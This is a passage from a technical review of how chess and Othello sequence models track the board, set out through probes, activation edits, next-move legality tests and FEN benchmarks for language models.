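This contrast probably exaggerates the difference in board knowledge. The test treats a move as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1 percent, and a single mismatch in up to 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. A model trained on human games might give a legal but unpopular move 1.2 percent after one opening and 0.8 percent after the other, and fail even though it tracks every disc correctly. Training on random games removes most of this problem because legal moves rarely have probabilities near the threshold.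 The experiment with replaced moves is better evidence because it checks only whether the moves the model chooses are legal. But both experiments use the networks from 2022, so they can't separate the effect of random play from that of a much larger training set.

### A different model

The main drawback of these designs is that they replace the model under investigation. If a network trained on 10 million random chess games makes legal moves 99.86 percent of the time, this shows that a network of that design can learn to track the board and apply the rules that well, but not that a network trained on Lichess games has done so. The Lichess network could predict Lichess games well with a less complete method, and its training puts little pressure on it to learn more.

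Another drawback of the even target is that it supplies information missing from the game records. For every position, the network is trained on the full list of movable pieces or legal destinations, which a program computes from the true board. Like RAP, the even target trains the ability that the experimenter then measures, but it does so on every move. A high score therefore shows that the network can learn the rules from direct instruction, but is weaker evidence that a model could infer them from games alone.

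Random play also changes which positions the network trains on. The random games average about 97 moves, compared with 70 for Lichess, 75 for Millionbase and 81 for the Stockfish games, and they never end in resignation. A network trained on them therefore gets more long games and more positions that players would normally have abandoned, but fewer of the orderly middlegames in which researchers usually test models trained on human games.

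The networks also differ in their remaining errors. In Balogh and Jelasity's tests, random-trained and even-target networks have most trouble with king moves, whose legality depends on every enemy piece that might attack the king. Next-token networks trained on the large human and engine collections have most trouble with pawn moves. A random-trained network is thus a poor guide to where a human-trained one will fail, and an experimenter has to examine the human-trained network itself to find out what it has learned about the board.

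## Reading the board and the player's skill from the model's activations

A linear probe reads the position from a network's activations, so an experimenter can examine a network trained on human games without changing its training games, training target or vocabulary. The probe doesn't use the network's move prediction, so a strong preference for one move can't hide a misplaced piece as it can in a destination-square probe. A linear probe can also look for the network's estimate of the players' skill, which shapes its move preferences.

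*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) read both the board and the player's skill from model activations. It used two networks trained on 16 million human games from Lichess, one with 8 layers and about 25 million parameters, the other with 16 layers and about 50 million. Both read games in SAN, one character at a time, so Bb5 is three tokens. SAN gives the type of piece that moves but usually omits the square it comes from, while UCI gives the square but omits the type of piece. The smaller network's moves were legal 99.6 percent of the time and the larger one's 99.8 percent.

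### One classifier for each square

For each layer l and each square i, the probe computes

P(i, l) = softmax(A(l) · W(i, l)).

A(l) is the list of 512 activations that the network produces at layer l. W(i, l) is a 512 × 13 table of learned weights, with one column for each of the 13 possible states of a square. Multiplying them gives 13 scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. In the running example, with White about to move, the probe for f1 should give its highest probability to a bishop belonging to the player to move, and the probe for e3 should give its highest probability to an empty square.

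Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games that were not in the network's training data and tested them on another 10,000. A probe this simple can't compute the position from the moves, because the position is not a weighted sum of them. If it reads the board accurately from the activations, the network has probably already done most of that computation.

The choice of labels strongly affects how well linear probes work. Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty in their Othello study. Linear probes did poorly, so the researchers had to use small neural networks as probes instead. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the network trained on random games again and changed only the labels, to "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These are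 the percentages of squares that each type of probe classified correctly.

| Probe | Earliest activations tested | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Small neural network, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

Suppose the network stores +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Then +1 means black on Black's turns and white on White's. A linear probe multiplies this number by a fixed weight, so a weight that picks out black discs on one turn picks out white ones on the next. The probe can still tell empty squares from occupied ones, which may be how it gets to 75 percent. A low score can mean that the experimenter chose the wrong labels, even though the network stores the information.

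For chess, Karvonen trained one set of 64 probes on positions where White is about to move and another set on positions where Black is. Within each set, "mine" always refers to the same colour.

### What 99.6 percent means

The table gives the best results from any layer, in percent. The right-hand column belongs to a separate probe for the players' skill.

| Network | Squares correct | Skill group correct |
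|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6 | 90.5 |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1 | 88.6 |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7 | 69.3 |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0 | 70.2 |

An untrained network gets about 75 percent because much of a chessboard is easy to guess. Half the squares are empty at the start of a game, and each capture adds another. Many pieces also stay on or near their starting squares. The difference between trained and untrained networks is larger for pieces than for empty squares. Karvonen also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted pieces that are correct with the share of actual pieces that the probe finds. For the knights of the player to move, the F1 score is 0.997 with the trained 16-layer network and 0.499 with the untrained one. For empty squares, the scores are 0.997 and 0.818.

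A high score per square overstates how often the whole board is right. If errors on different squares were independent, the larger network's probe would get all 64 squares right in 0.996⁶⁴, or about 77 percent, of positions, and the smaller network's probe in about 56 percent. Errors are unlikely to be independent, since a probe that puts a knight on the wrong square also gets the knight's true square wrong. If errors always came in such pairs, and the pairs were independent, about 88 percent of the larger network's boards would be fully correct. However the errors are distributed, at least 74 percent of its boards must be fully correct, because the probe averages 0.26 wrong squares per position.

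Unlike a piece-letter prompt, the probe covers every square, whatever stands on it, though not castling rights or en passant status.

Accuracy is highest in the middle to late layers. It peaks at layer 6 in the 8-layer network, and the 16-layer network reaches a similar level only at layer 12. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) reports a peak at layers 7 and 8 of a 12-layer network. That network was trained on UCI games, with the same tokens for squares as in the 2021 experiments, so the pattern does not depend on SAN.

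Davis and colleagues also checked whether the activations depend on the position or on the moves that led to it, by comparing different move sequences that end in the same position. In every layer, the activations for these sequences were more alike than activations in general, and this gap in similarity grew with depth. A network that represents the board should show this pattern. But such sequences usually contain many of the same moves in a different order, so a network that stored only which moves had occurred might produce some of the same similarity.

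### A probe for skill

Move preference can't be shown in a simple diagram the way a board can, but it depends partly on the players' strength. Lichess records each player's Elo rating, which rises and falls with results. Karvonen's networks never saw these ratings, but estimating them would help a network predict human moves, because weak and strong players choose different moves in the same position.

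Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, against 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor guess was usually close. Karvonen then ran a clearer test, training a probe to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050. With the larger network, it was right 90.5 percent of the time. A probe on an untrained network was right 69.3 percent of the time, so some evidence of skill is easy to pick up from the moves alone.

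Unlike board accuracy, skill accuracy is highest at the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the board and a range of possible moves while it estimates skill separately, and that the skill estimate then affects which move it selects. In the notation used for destination squares, with m for a move and k for a skill level, this would be

P(m | prefix) = Σ_b Σ_k P(b, k | prefix) × P(m | b, k).

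The rules limit P(m | b, k) to the same legal moves at every skill level, so only the preferences among those moves depend on k. If the network keeps its estimates of the board and of skill separate, an experimenter should be able to change one without changing the other. Skill doesn't fully determine preference, though, since two players with the same rating may favour quite different openings.

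### Deleting a piece

A probe's weights also provide a way to edit the network. The column for "my pawn" on c2 is a direction in the space of activations, and subtracting it should make the network treat c2 as though the pawn were not there. The general form is

x′ = x + αp,

where x is the list of activations, p the direction and α the strength of the edit. A negative α removes a piece.

Karvonen tried this on 5,000 positions, each time deleting from the activations a piece that the network was about to move and leaving the written moves unchanged. Karvonen then sampled five moves from the network's predictions for each position and checked whether they were legal on the real board and on a board without the piece. The table shows the percentage of legal moves.

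| Network | Edit | Legal on the real board | Legal on the board without the piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | None | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers | Piece deleted | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers | None | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers | Piece deleted | 81.8 | 90.4 |

The edit might have raised legality from 40.5 to 92.0 percent by changing the network's move preferences rather than its representation of the board. If the edit only made the network less likely to move the removed piece, legality on the edited board would still rise, because nearly all the network's other moves would be legal with or without that piece.

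The figures for the real board count against this. After the edit, 92.0 percent of the larger network's moves are legal on the board without the piece, but only 85.4 percent are legal on the real board, which still has it. At least 6.6 percent of the moves must therefore be legal only if the piece is gone, such as a queen move to the square where the pawn still stands. Without the edit, the network makes almost no illegal moves. In the running example, an equivalent move would be the bishop going from f1 to h3 after the edit deletes the pawn on g2.

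Davis and colleagues give an example that separates the explanations better. After e2e4 d7d5, their network gave 75.8 percent of its probability to moving White's pawn on e4, which can capture on d5. They then edited only Black's pawns, moving them from d5 and e7 to d7 and e5, so that the e4 pawn could neither capture nor advance. After the edit, the network gave almost no probability to moving the e4 pawn and 76 percent to moving White's pawn on d2.

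That is a single position, but their larger test agrees with Karvonen's. On average, deleting a piece raised the total probability of legal continuations on the edited board from 41.0 to 88.8 percent. When they added random directions of the same length, the network's top prediction stayed the same 98.75 percent of the time, compared with 0.05 percent for the probe's direction, so the effect comes from the particular direction and not from disturbing the network.

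Networks trained on random Othello games provide a cleaner test because they have no strategic preferences for an edit to change. Nanda and colleagues compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Without an edit, the predictions had 2.72 errors per position, counting both missing and extra moves. Changing the owner of a disc in the activations reduced this to 0.10. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) edited several squares at once and still found almost no errors, although they tried many edit strengths for each position.

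Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, found that edits to a chess model's activations succeed about 92 percent of the time at a suitable strength, but after the first move only a narrow range of strengths works. Weaker edits do little, and stronger ones damage the output. Karvonen reached about 98 percent by searching for a strength that worked in each position. That figure is an upper limit, because the search uses the right answer to choose the strength.

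### Changing the skill level

To edit skill, Karvonen computed a skill vector by averaging the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding this vector should make the network predict stronger play, and subtracting it should make it predict weaker play. The table shows win rates in percent over 5,000 games against the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win.

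| Network and opening | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves first | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves first | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Subtracting the skill vector cut the larger network's win rate from 69.6 to 11.9 percent, while more than 98 percent of its moves remained legal. Adding the vector helped little from the normal starting position. Karvonen suggests that there may have been little room for improvement because the average player in the training games, rated 1690, was already stronger than the network.

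Starting games with twenty random moves reduced the larger network's win rate to 16.7 percent. Adding the skill vector raised it to 43.2 percent, recovering about half of what the network had lost. The vector contains no information about the position in any particular game, so the network must still have had much of what it needed to play better, and the low win rate alone doesn't show that it had lost track of the board.

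Karvonen proposes that a network trained to imitate people infers from random moves that the players are weak, and so predicts more weak moves. To test this, Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and the probe classified 99.4 percent of them as low-skill. This result alone would be weak evidence, because the probe was not trained on such games and could output only two labels. Together with the effect of the skill vector, it makes the explanation plausible.

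This also complicates tests that use random openings to study board knowledge. A random opening makes the position unfamiliar and also lowers the network's estimate of the players' skill, so either could cause a drop in performance.

### How separate are board and skill?

In psychology, a double dissociation occurs when one kind of damage impairs ability A but not B, and another impairs B but not A. Karvonen's two edits come close to this pattern. The skill vector changes how well the network plays without making many of its moves illegal, and deleting a piece changes which moves it treats as legal.

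The skill half of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Karvonen chose the strength of the edit so that legality would stay above 98 percent. A much larger edit makes the network output illegal moves and random characters. The result shows that playing strength can fall a long way before legality does, but not that the edit leaves legality unaffected. The rate of illegal moves could still have risen as much as tenfold, from the larger network's usual 0.2 percent to 2 percent. Legality is also only an indirect measure of board knowledge. Running the board probe after the skill edit would test the claim directly.

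The evidence from editing the board state is also incomplete. Deleting the pawn on c2 made the network's other pawns less distinct in the probe's output too, and 8 percent of the moves after such edits were illegal on the intended board. To show that the edit doesn't change skill, an experimenter would have to run the skill probe afterwards, or have a chess engine judge whether the new moves are as good for the edited position as the old ones were for the real position. Win rates wouldn't show this, because a network that represents the pieces on the wrong squares will lose games however good its strategy is.

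In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) probed a different kind of model, Maia-2, which predicts human moves from a position and the players' ratings. They picked positions where the model blunders at the lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones, and varied only the rating. The model chose the best move 14.4 percent of the time at the lowest setting and 89.4 percent of the time at ratings of 1800 to 1999. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, remained about 96 percent accurate at every rating level.

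Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, and the lowest group rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. The weaker setting evidently kept most of the information needed for the better move. This supports the idea that a model can change its level of play without losing its knowledge of the position, but it doesn't test state tracking, because Maia-2 receives the board as input and has no moves to replay.

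Its successor, Maia-3, is designed to represent every rating as a point on a straight line between a "weak" vector and a "strong" one, as *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* describes. Karvonen found a similar direction in networks that had learned it from the games alone.

### The case against the probed board

Balogh and Jelasity argue that the board a probe reads has little connection to the moves a network predicts. They trained a linear probe on the last layer of each of their 24 chess networks and tested the connection in several ways.

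If the network predicted moves from the probed board, changing the activations to improve the board might also affect the moves. In one test of this, Balogh and Jelasity compared the gradient of the probe's loss on the board with the gradient of the network's loss on its next prediction. Each gradient gives the direction in which changing the activations would affect that loss most quickly. The two gradients were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine distance between 0.966 and 1.000, where 0 means identical directions and 1 means perpendicular ones.

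They also looked at the illegal moves that networks made against the opponent that tries to confuse the board probe. If a network moves illegally because it has the wrong board, the move should be legal on the board that the probe reads, but usually it was not. The paper's caption and main text describe the percentages behind this result in opposite ways. This section uses the caption's version because only that version fits the argument. The results are for ordinary next-token training.

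| Training games | Average cosine distance | Illegal moves that the probed board would allow, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 0.989 | 38.6 |
| Random, 2 million | 0.990 | 27.9 |
| Random, 10 million | 0.989 | 14.4 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 0.984 | 30.5 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 0.978 | 18.1 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 0.966 | 19.3 |

For the Lichess network, a misplaced piece on the probed board could explain only about a fifth of the illegal moves. Confusing the probe was also a poor way to cause errors. An opponent that tried to do so beat the network in about 6 percent of games, while one that moved at random won 10.7 percent.

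The Lichess version of the network trained to output the board as well as the next token gave almost perfect board output but still made illegal moves. Only 2.3 percent of those moves would have been legal on the probed board. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the extracted boards play no causal role in next-token prediction in most of their models.

### Middle layers and last layers

The disagreement with Karvonen is smaller than it seems, because the two studies covered different parts of the network. Karvonen deleted pieces mainly in the middle and later layers, and also tried editing one layer at a time in the 8-layer network. These are the percentages of moves that were legal on the edited board.

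| Layer edited | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 |

Without any edit the figure is 41.0 percent, so deleting a piece at the last layer has almost no effect. Both sets of results could arise if a network works out the board in its middle layers, uses it there to choose a move, and carries a copy to the last layer, where only the final step from activations to token scores remains. A probe could read the copy accurately, but changing it would come too late to affect the choice.

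Other networks behave similarly. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained a network on Othello games written in two codes. Rotating its activations at any layer except the last could make it continue a game in the other code. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision network that counts objects. In its final layers, a probe could read the count with over 90 percent accuracy from the parts of the activations that represent the objects, but replacing those parts didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but replacing the corresponding parts there did change the answer.

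The gradient test is also weak because two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a cosine distance near 1 is the normal result unless something aligns them. In addition, the board gradient adds up errors from all 64 squares, while the move gradient comes from the difference between the network's prediction and one recorded token, which is often a matter of preference. Even a network that relied heavily on its board representation might therefore show little alignment between the two gradients.

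The evidence from illegal moves is harder to dismiss, but it supports a narrower claim. If the probed board is right and the move is illegal on it, the network may have tracked the position correctly and then failed to apply the rules. That failure doesn't imply that the network ignores the board when it moves correctly, or that the information has disappeared by the time the network scores its options. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the example of a model whose top answer is always the same, while its score for another answer reveals the correct one every time. Similarly, a chess network's scores could reflect the board even if it ranks an illegal square just above a legal one.

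The percentages also depend on how accurate the probe is. Balogh and Jelasity labelled pieces as black or white instead of mine or yours, and their probe got 97.0 percent of squares right for the ordinary Lichess network, which leaves almost two wrong squares per board. For the network trained on 500,000 random games, the probe got 84.2 percent right, which leaves about ten wrong squares, and a decoded board with that many errors will allow many illegal moves by accident. The fall from 38.6 to 14.4 percent with more random games may therefore partly reflect better probes.

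Differences in notation or network design are unlikely to explain the dispute, because Davis and colleagues used UCI games and a 12-layer GPT-2 design, as Balogh and Jelasity did, and their edits worked. The evidence suggests that the board represented in the middle layers influences the moves, at least in ordinary positions. But Davis and colleagues tested only about the first 17 moves of human games, counting each side's turn as one, so their results don't show whether a network still relies on its board late in a strange game, where Balogh and Jelasity found many of their failures. Editing the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's networks in those positions would help answer that question.

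A network that uses its internal representation of the board may also use other information. In the Othello network, Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer that had the whole board right with the first that had all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. Editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in the second half of the game. The network may therefore have both a method that uses the full position and a shortcut for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves.

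### What a probe can pick up by itself

Only an intervention can show that a network uses the information a probe reads, and not every intervention does. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a network that solves Sudokus and mazes. Probes could read many features of the puzzles from its activations, but removing the probes' directions affected the output no more than removing random ones. In chess, Davis and colleagues got the opposite result when they compared their edits with a random control, so the edits are stronger evidence of use than the probe's accuracy.

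Human games create another difficulty because their pieces stand in familiar patterns. After White castles kingside, the king is usually on g1, a rook on f1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. A probe for f1 could do well by detecting that White has castled, even if the network had no separate record of the rook. Yuan and Søgaard list such misleading correlations among the main weaknesses of probing. These correlations may also explain why deleting one pawn blurred the others, although too strong an edit could have the same effect.

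Balogh and Jelasity's results suggest how much familiar patterns might contribute. They also calculated accuracy over only the squares that held a piece or were predicted to hold one, because their probes leaned towards predicting empty squares. On this measure, the probe scored 74.7 percent for the network trained on 500,000 Millionbase games and 60.1 percent for the one trained on 500,000 random games, although the two networks make legal moves almost equally often.

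Some of this 15-point gap may arise because random games are longer and harder to follow. The rest could come from the probe having learned where pieces usually stand. A fairer test would train the probe on ordinary games and then apply it to the same network after random legal moves, when a king on g1 no longer makes a rook on f1 likely.

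## Asking for the whole position, or supplying it

Questions about single pieces leave most of the board untested, and answers to questions about moves also depend on the model's knowledge of the rules and its move preference. To avoid this, a researcher can either ask the model to state the complete position without choosing a move, or include the position in the input so that the model doesn't have to work it out from the moves.

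### Training a network to output every position

Walker and Lyons trained networks on 10 million Lichess games to output the full position after every move. They describe a position with 75 labels: one for each square, one for whose turn it is, four for castling rights, two for en passant, and four for FEN's two move counters. With m for a move and s for a label, training reduces

L = −(1 / (75(T + 1))) Σₜ Σⱼ log p(sₜ,ⱼ | m₁, …, mₜ),

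where j runs over the 75 labels and t over the positions in a game of T moves, including the starting position. In the notation used for destination squares, the network outputs its estimate of the board, P(b | prefix), and nothing else. It has to learn what each move does to the board, such as shifting the rook when a player castles, but not which moves are legal or popular.

The main score counts a position as correct only if all 75 labels are right. On human games, a transformer with about 8 million parameters got 99.45 percent of labels right but only 74.44 percent of positions.

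Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent networks, which keep a running summary of the game as an LSTM does. They tested each network on 10,000 new human games and 10,000 games of random legal moves. The random games are much longer, averaging 328 moves against 69, counting each side's turn as one move, so they made a third test set by cutting the random games to the lengths of the human ones. The table shows the percentage of positions that were entirely correct. The last column ignores the move counters, so it matches the definition of board state used here.

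| Network | Human games, about 8 million parameters | Human games, 35 to 43 million | Random, human lengths, 35 to 43 million | Random, full length, 35 to 43 million | Random, full length, without counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.44 | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 | 81.10 |
| SLiCE | 96.57 | 99.95 | 96.60 | 73.46 | 84.64 |
| Mamba-3 | 98.13 | 99.99 | 99.03 | 81.13 | 92.01 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.12 | 99.96 | 98.71 | 61.19 | 87.43 |

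A transformer has a fixed number of layers regardless of game length, whereas a recurrent network performs another update for every move. Earlier theoretical work suggested that this difference would put transformers at a disadvantage in state tracking, and it clearly does at the smaller size. With more layers and parameters, the disadvantage mostly disappears for games of ordinary length, and the largest transformer does slightly better than SLiCE on the length-matched random games.

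The last two columns rank the networks differently. Gated DeltaNet has the lowest score on long random games, but without the counters it is second best. Between moves 240 and 260 it gets only 13 percent of positions entirely right, although 98.6 percent of its labels are correct, or about one wrong label per position. Much of its apparent difficulty with long games therefore comes from miscounting moves, which doesn't affect where the pieces are.

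The difference between human and random games of the same length is more informative. The largest transformer gets about 4 positions in 10,000 wrong in human games and 262 in random ones. The networks don't choose moves, so a preference for good moves can't directly cause these errors. But a network trained on human games can still learn to expect familiar positions. In UCI notation, for example, e1g1 can mean that White castles kingside or that a rook or queen moves from e1 to g1. A network that always put a king on g1 after e1g1 would usually be right in human games, but wrong whenever a rook or queen had made the move.

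Walker and Lyons ruled out two simpler explanations for why the networks score higher on human games than on random ones. Every move in the random games also occurs in the training games, so the networks were not meeting unknown tokens. The high scores on human games don't come from memorised positions either, because the four largest networks still got 99.93 to 99.98 percent right on positions that never occurred in training. The networks may instead use common patterns, or their update method may work less well in unusual positions.

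As with the even target for legal moves, these scores measure what a type of network can learn when training supplies the answer. An average training game provides about 5,100 correct labels describing its positions, while next-token training on the same game would provide about 135 tokens of moves and no description of the board. A score of 99.96 percent therefore doesn't show that a transformer trained to predict moves tracks the board this well, or at all. Low scores are more useful for judging such a model, because a network that can't learn to track positions with a label for every square probably won't learn to do so from moves alone with similar data.

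### Asking a language model to write the board

General language models write text, so researchers can ask them for a position without building a special output. But early evaluations mostly kept the destination-square question. In 2023, the main *ChessGPT* model scored 99.5 percent on short games, 97.7 percent on medium games and 98.1 percent on long games in the BIG-bench version of this question.

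LLaMA-7B, a general model without special training in chess, scored 29.5, 39.3 and 53.0 percent. Its accuracy rose with the length of the game, although longer games should be harder to track. This may be because a longer record contains more examples of moves to copy. Whatever the cause, the rise makes the score a poor measure of tracking.

*ChessGPT* also asked for the whole position in FEN. In the running example, the correct answer is

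r1bqkbnr/pppp1pp1/2n4p/4p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 0 4

FEN lists the ranks from 8 down to 1, with capital letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. The remaining fields give the side to move, castling rights, any en passant square, and the two move counters.

The project scored answers by edit distance, the number of single characters to insert, delete or replace to correct the text, and converted this to a similarity between 0 and 100 percent. Given games in UCI notation, the main model reached 95.1 percent similarity on short games, 89.9 on medium ones and 85.7 on long ones. Given games in standard notation, which names the moving piece, it reached 96.7, 94.8 and 95.4 percent. The model's training had included examples of both conversions, so these scores partly reflect direct training on the task.

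String similarity is an odd way to measure board errors. In the running example, correcting a White pawn placed on d3 instead of d4 takes five edits. Restoring a missing White king takes only one, although chess can't be played without a king.

*Tracking World States with Language Models* proposes scoring a model's stated position by the moves it allows. A program plays m random legal moves from the model's position, then checks whether the same sequence is legal from the true position. The *precision* is the share of sequences that pass. The *recall* is the share that pass when the program draws sequences from the true position and checks them against the model's. The program supplies the rules and draws the moves at random, so neither the model's knowledge of the rules nor its move preferences affect the score.

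The study gave GPT-4o 10,000 Lichess games, cut to lengths between 5 and 50 moves, and asked for the FEN. For sequences of four moves, precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. If every move in a sequence had the same chance of being legal, that chance would have fallen from 88 to 35 percent. The new score and edit distance ranked the answers similarly overall, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but this correlation weakened as the games got longer, so the choice of score matters most where the model makes the most errors.

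A poor FEN is still weak evidence that a model has lost track of the position. According to the study, the wording of the prompt can change the answer considerably, and a model might track the board but make mistakes when writing it down. GPT-4o's reliably legal next moves could mean that it tracked the board more accurately than it could write it down, or that it found legal moves without needing to track much of the board.

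### Different boards, same legal moves

Scoring by allowed moves can also miss errors in the board state. In the running example, Black's last move was h7h6. Suppose a model's board state still has the pawn on h7. White has the same 36 legal moves on the true board and the wrong one. The bishop's move from c1 to h6 is on both lists, although it is a capture on the true board and a move to an empty square on the wrong one. With m = 1, precision and recall are both perfect. No destination-square probe could detect the mistake from legality either, whichever white piece it used.

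Longer sequences reveal the error only weakly. If White plays a2a3, Black has 31 legal moves on the true board and 32 on the wrong one, and 29 are on both lists. The differences all involve the h-pawn or the pieces behind it. For example, the rook on h8 can move to h7 only on the true board, and the knight on g8 can move to h6 only on the wrong one. About 91 percent of Black's legal moves on the wrong board are also legal on the true one, whereas an exact-board score would mark the position wrong immediately.

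Next-token training may encourage such errors, because two boards with the same legal moves can require similar predictions. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues found that wrong Othello boards often allowed exactly the right moves, then tested whether networks treat boards with the same legal moves as alike.

In one experiment, researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network further on 100 move sequences, each with the label of the board it leads to. They then checked how the network labelled other sequences, and repeated the whole procedure with 100 different sets of labels. If a network groups sequences by board, two sequences that lead to different boards should get matching labels only by chance. If it groups them by legal moves, sequences that lead to different boards with the same legal moves should get matching labels more often than chance.

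The table shows how well the networks distinguished different boards, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no information.

| Network | Different boards, same legal moves | Different boards, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

All five networks were worse at distinguishing boards that have the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks tend to extrapolate from the set of legal moves instead of the board. However, boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in other ways, such as differing in fewer discs, and the comparison doesn't control for this.

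Another of their results suggests that the networks represent more than the legal moves. They trained the transformer further to predict which player has more discs, which the list of legal moves doesn't determine. It was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for the same design without earlier training on Othello. Linear probes can also read the state of nearly every square from a similar network. The evidence is consistent with a network that has most of the board available but most readily uses the parts that affect the next move. A score based only on those parts will overestimate how well the network represents the whole board.

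### Putting the board in the prompt

Supplying the position should remove state tracking from the task. Any remaining errors then come from reading the board, applying the rules or choosing a move. Wen and colleagues separate some of these abilities in their 2025 benchmark. Each of its 3,500 questions starts from a given position, usually in FEN. The *structural* category includes tasks such as listing all the pieces or all legal moves. Other categories cover tactical patterns, short puzzles, judging who is ahead, and choosing the right commentary.

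With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5 answered 97 percent of the structural questions correctly, but only 40 percent of those about who is ahead, where guessing would give 20 percent. It could evidently read most positions that it couldn't evaluate. However, three of the 11 structural tasks test more than reading. In these, the model is given a position and up to 15 further moves and must produce the new FEN, which requires tracking the state from a known start.

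Reading a FEN also takes work. To find what is on h6 in the running example, a model has to locate the third rank in the text, "2n4p", and count two empty squares, a knight, four empty squares and a pawn. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes put a knight on the wrong square or invented a piece, even though the correct position was in the prompt. If a model makes an illegal move when given the FEN, it may have the board wrong, but not because it lost track of the game.

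Adding a plain list of pieces and squares to the FEN raised accuracy over the whole benchmark from 14.5 to 23.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 24.1 to 31.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the list contains nothing that the FEN doesn't. One task asks for this very list, so adding it gives away up to 100 answers, or 2.9 percentage points. At least 6.1 points of Haiku's improvement and 4.0 points of Flash's must therefore come from questions where the list only made the position easier to read.

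The model can also look up the board while it works. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) examines language models that write chess commentary. Weaker models often named pieces on the wrong squares. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly avoided this, but their descriptions of possible continuations became inconsistent after several moves. Giving the models tools that reported the current board and checked whether moves were legal removed most of these basic errors. The remaining errors were mainly tactical, such as overlooking a defence. Because the tools supplied both the board and the rules, the improvement doesn't show how many of the errors came from losing track of the board.

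### Board shown, board hidden

A direct comparison would put the same questions to a model with and without the board. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) come close to this with a benchmark that provides the board for some chess questions and only the moves for others. For the questions with a board, they took positions from Lichess puzzles, played 14 random legal moves to make them unfamiliar, and printed the result as a grid. Some questions are about the current position, such as whether a piece is defended, and others are about what would be true after one or two more moves.

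Without being shown the board, models had to count one side's captured pieces over a sequence of 25 to 88 moves, or name a legal move after a long game in standard notation. These are some of the error rates, in percent.

| Model | Board shown, current position | Board shown, after further moves | Moves only, count captures | Moves only, name a legal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning on | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
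| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 47.3 | 43.0 | 85.4 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning on | 7.3 | 13.0 | 75.0 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 22.7 | 48.0 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 51.3 | 53.0 | 91.7 | 90.0 |

GPT-4o's error rate rises from about 51 percent with the board to over 90 percent without it, but this is weak evidence that the model fails to track the state. The questions about the current position have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would be wrong about half the time, and GPT-4o did no better than that even when given the board. The questions asked without the board require a number or a move, which is much harder to guess.

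Claude Opus 4.6 shows the opposite pattern, making far fewer errors when given only the moves. The tasks with and without the board are different, so hiding the board can't have made the same task easier. At least one of the tasks doesn't require a board. In Liu and colleagues' example of counting captures, the prompt gives each move in standard notation, which marks captures with an x. A model can count the x's in White's moves to find how many black pieces have been captured, without tracking where any piece stands.

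Naming a legal move depends more on the position, but a model can still often do it with a shortcut. In one example, White's last move was Kd2 and the king is the only white piece that can move. Five of its eight neighbouring squares are legal, so a model that read only Kd2 and picked a neighbouring square at random would be right 62.5 percent of the time.
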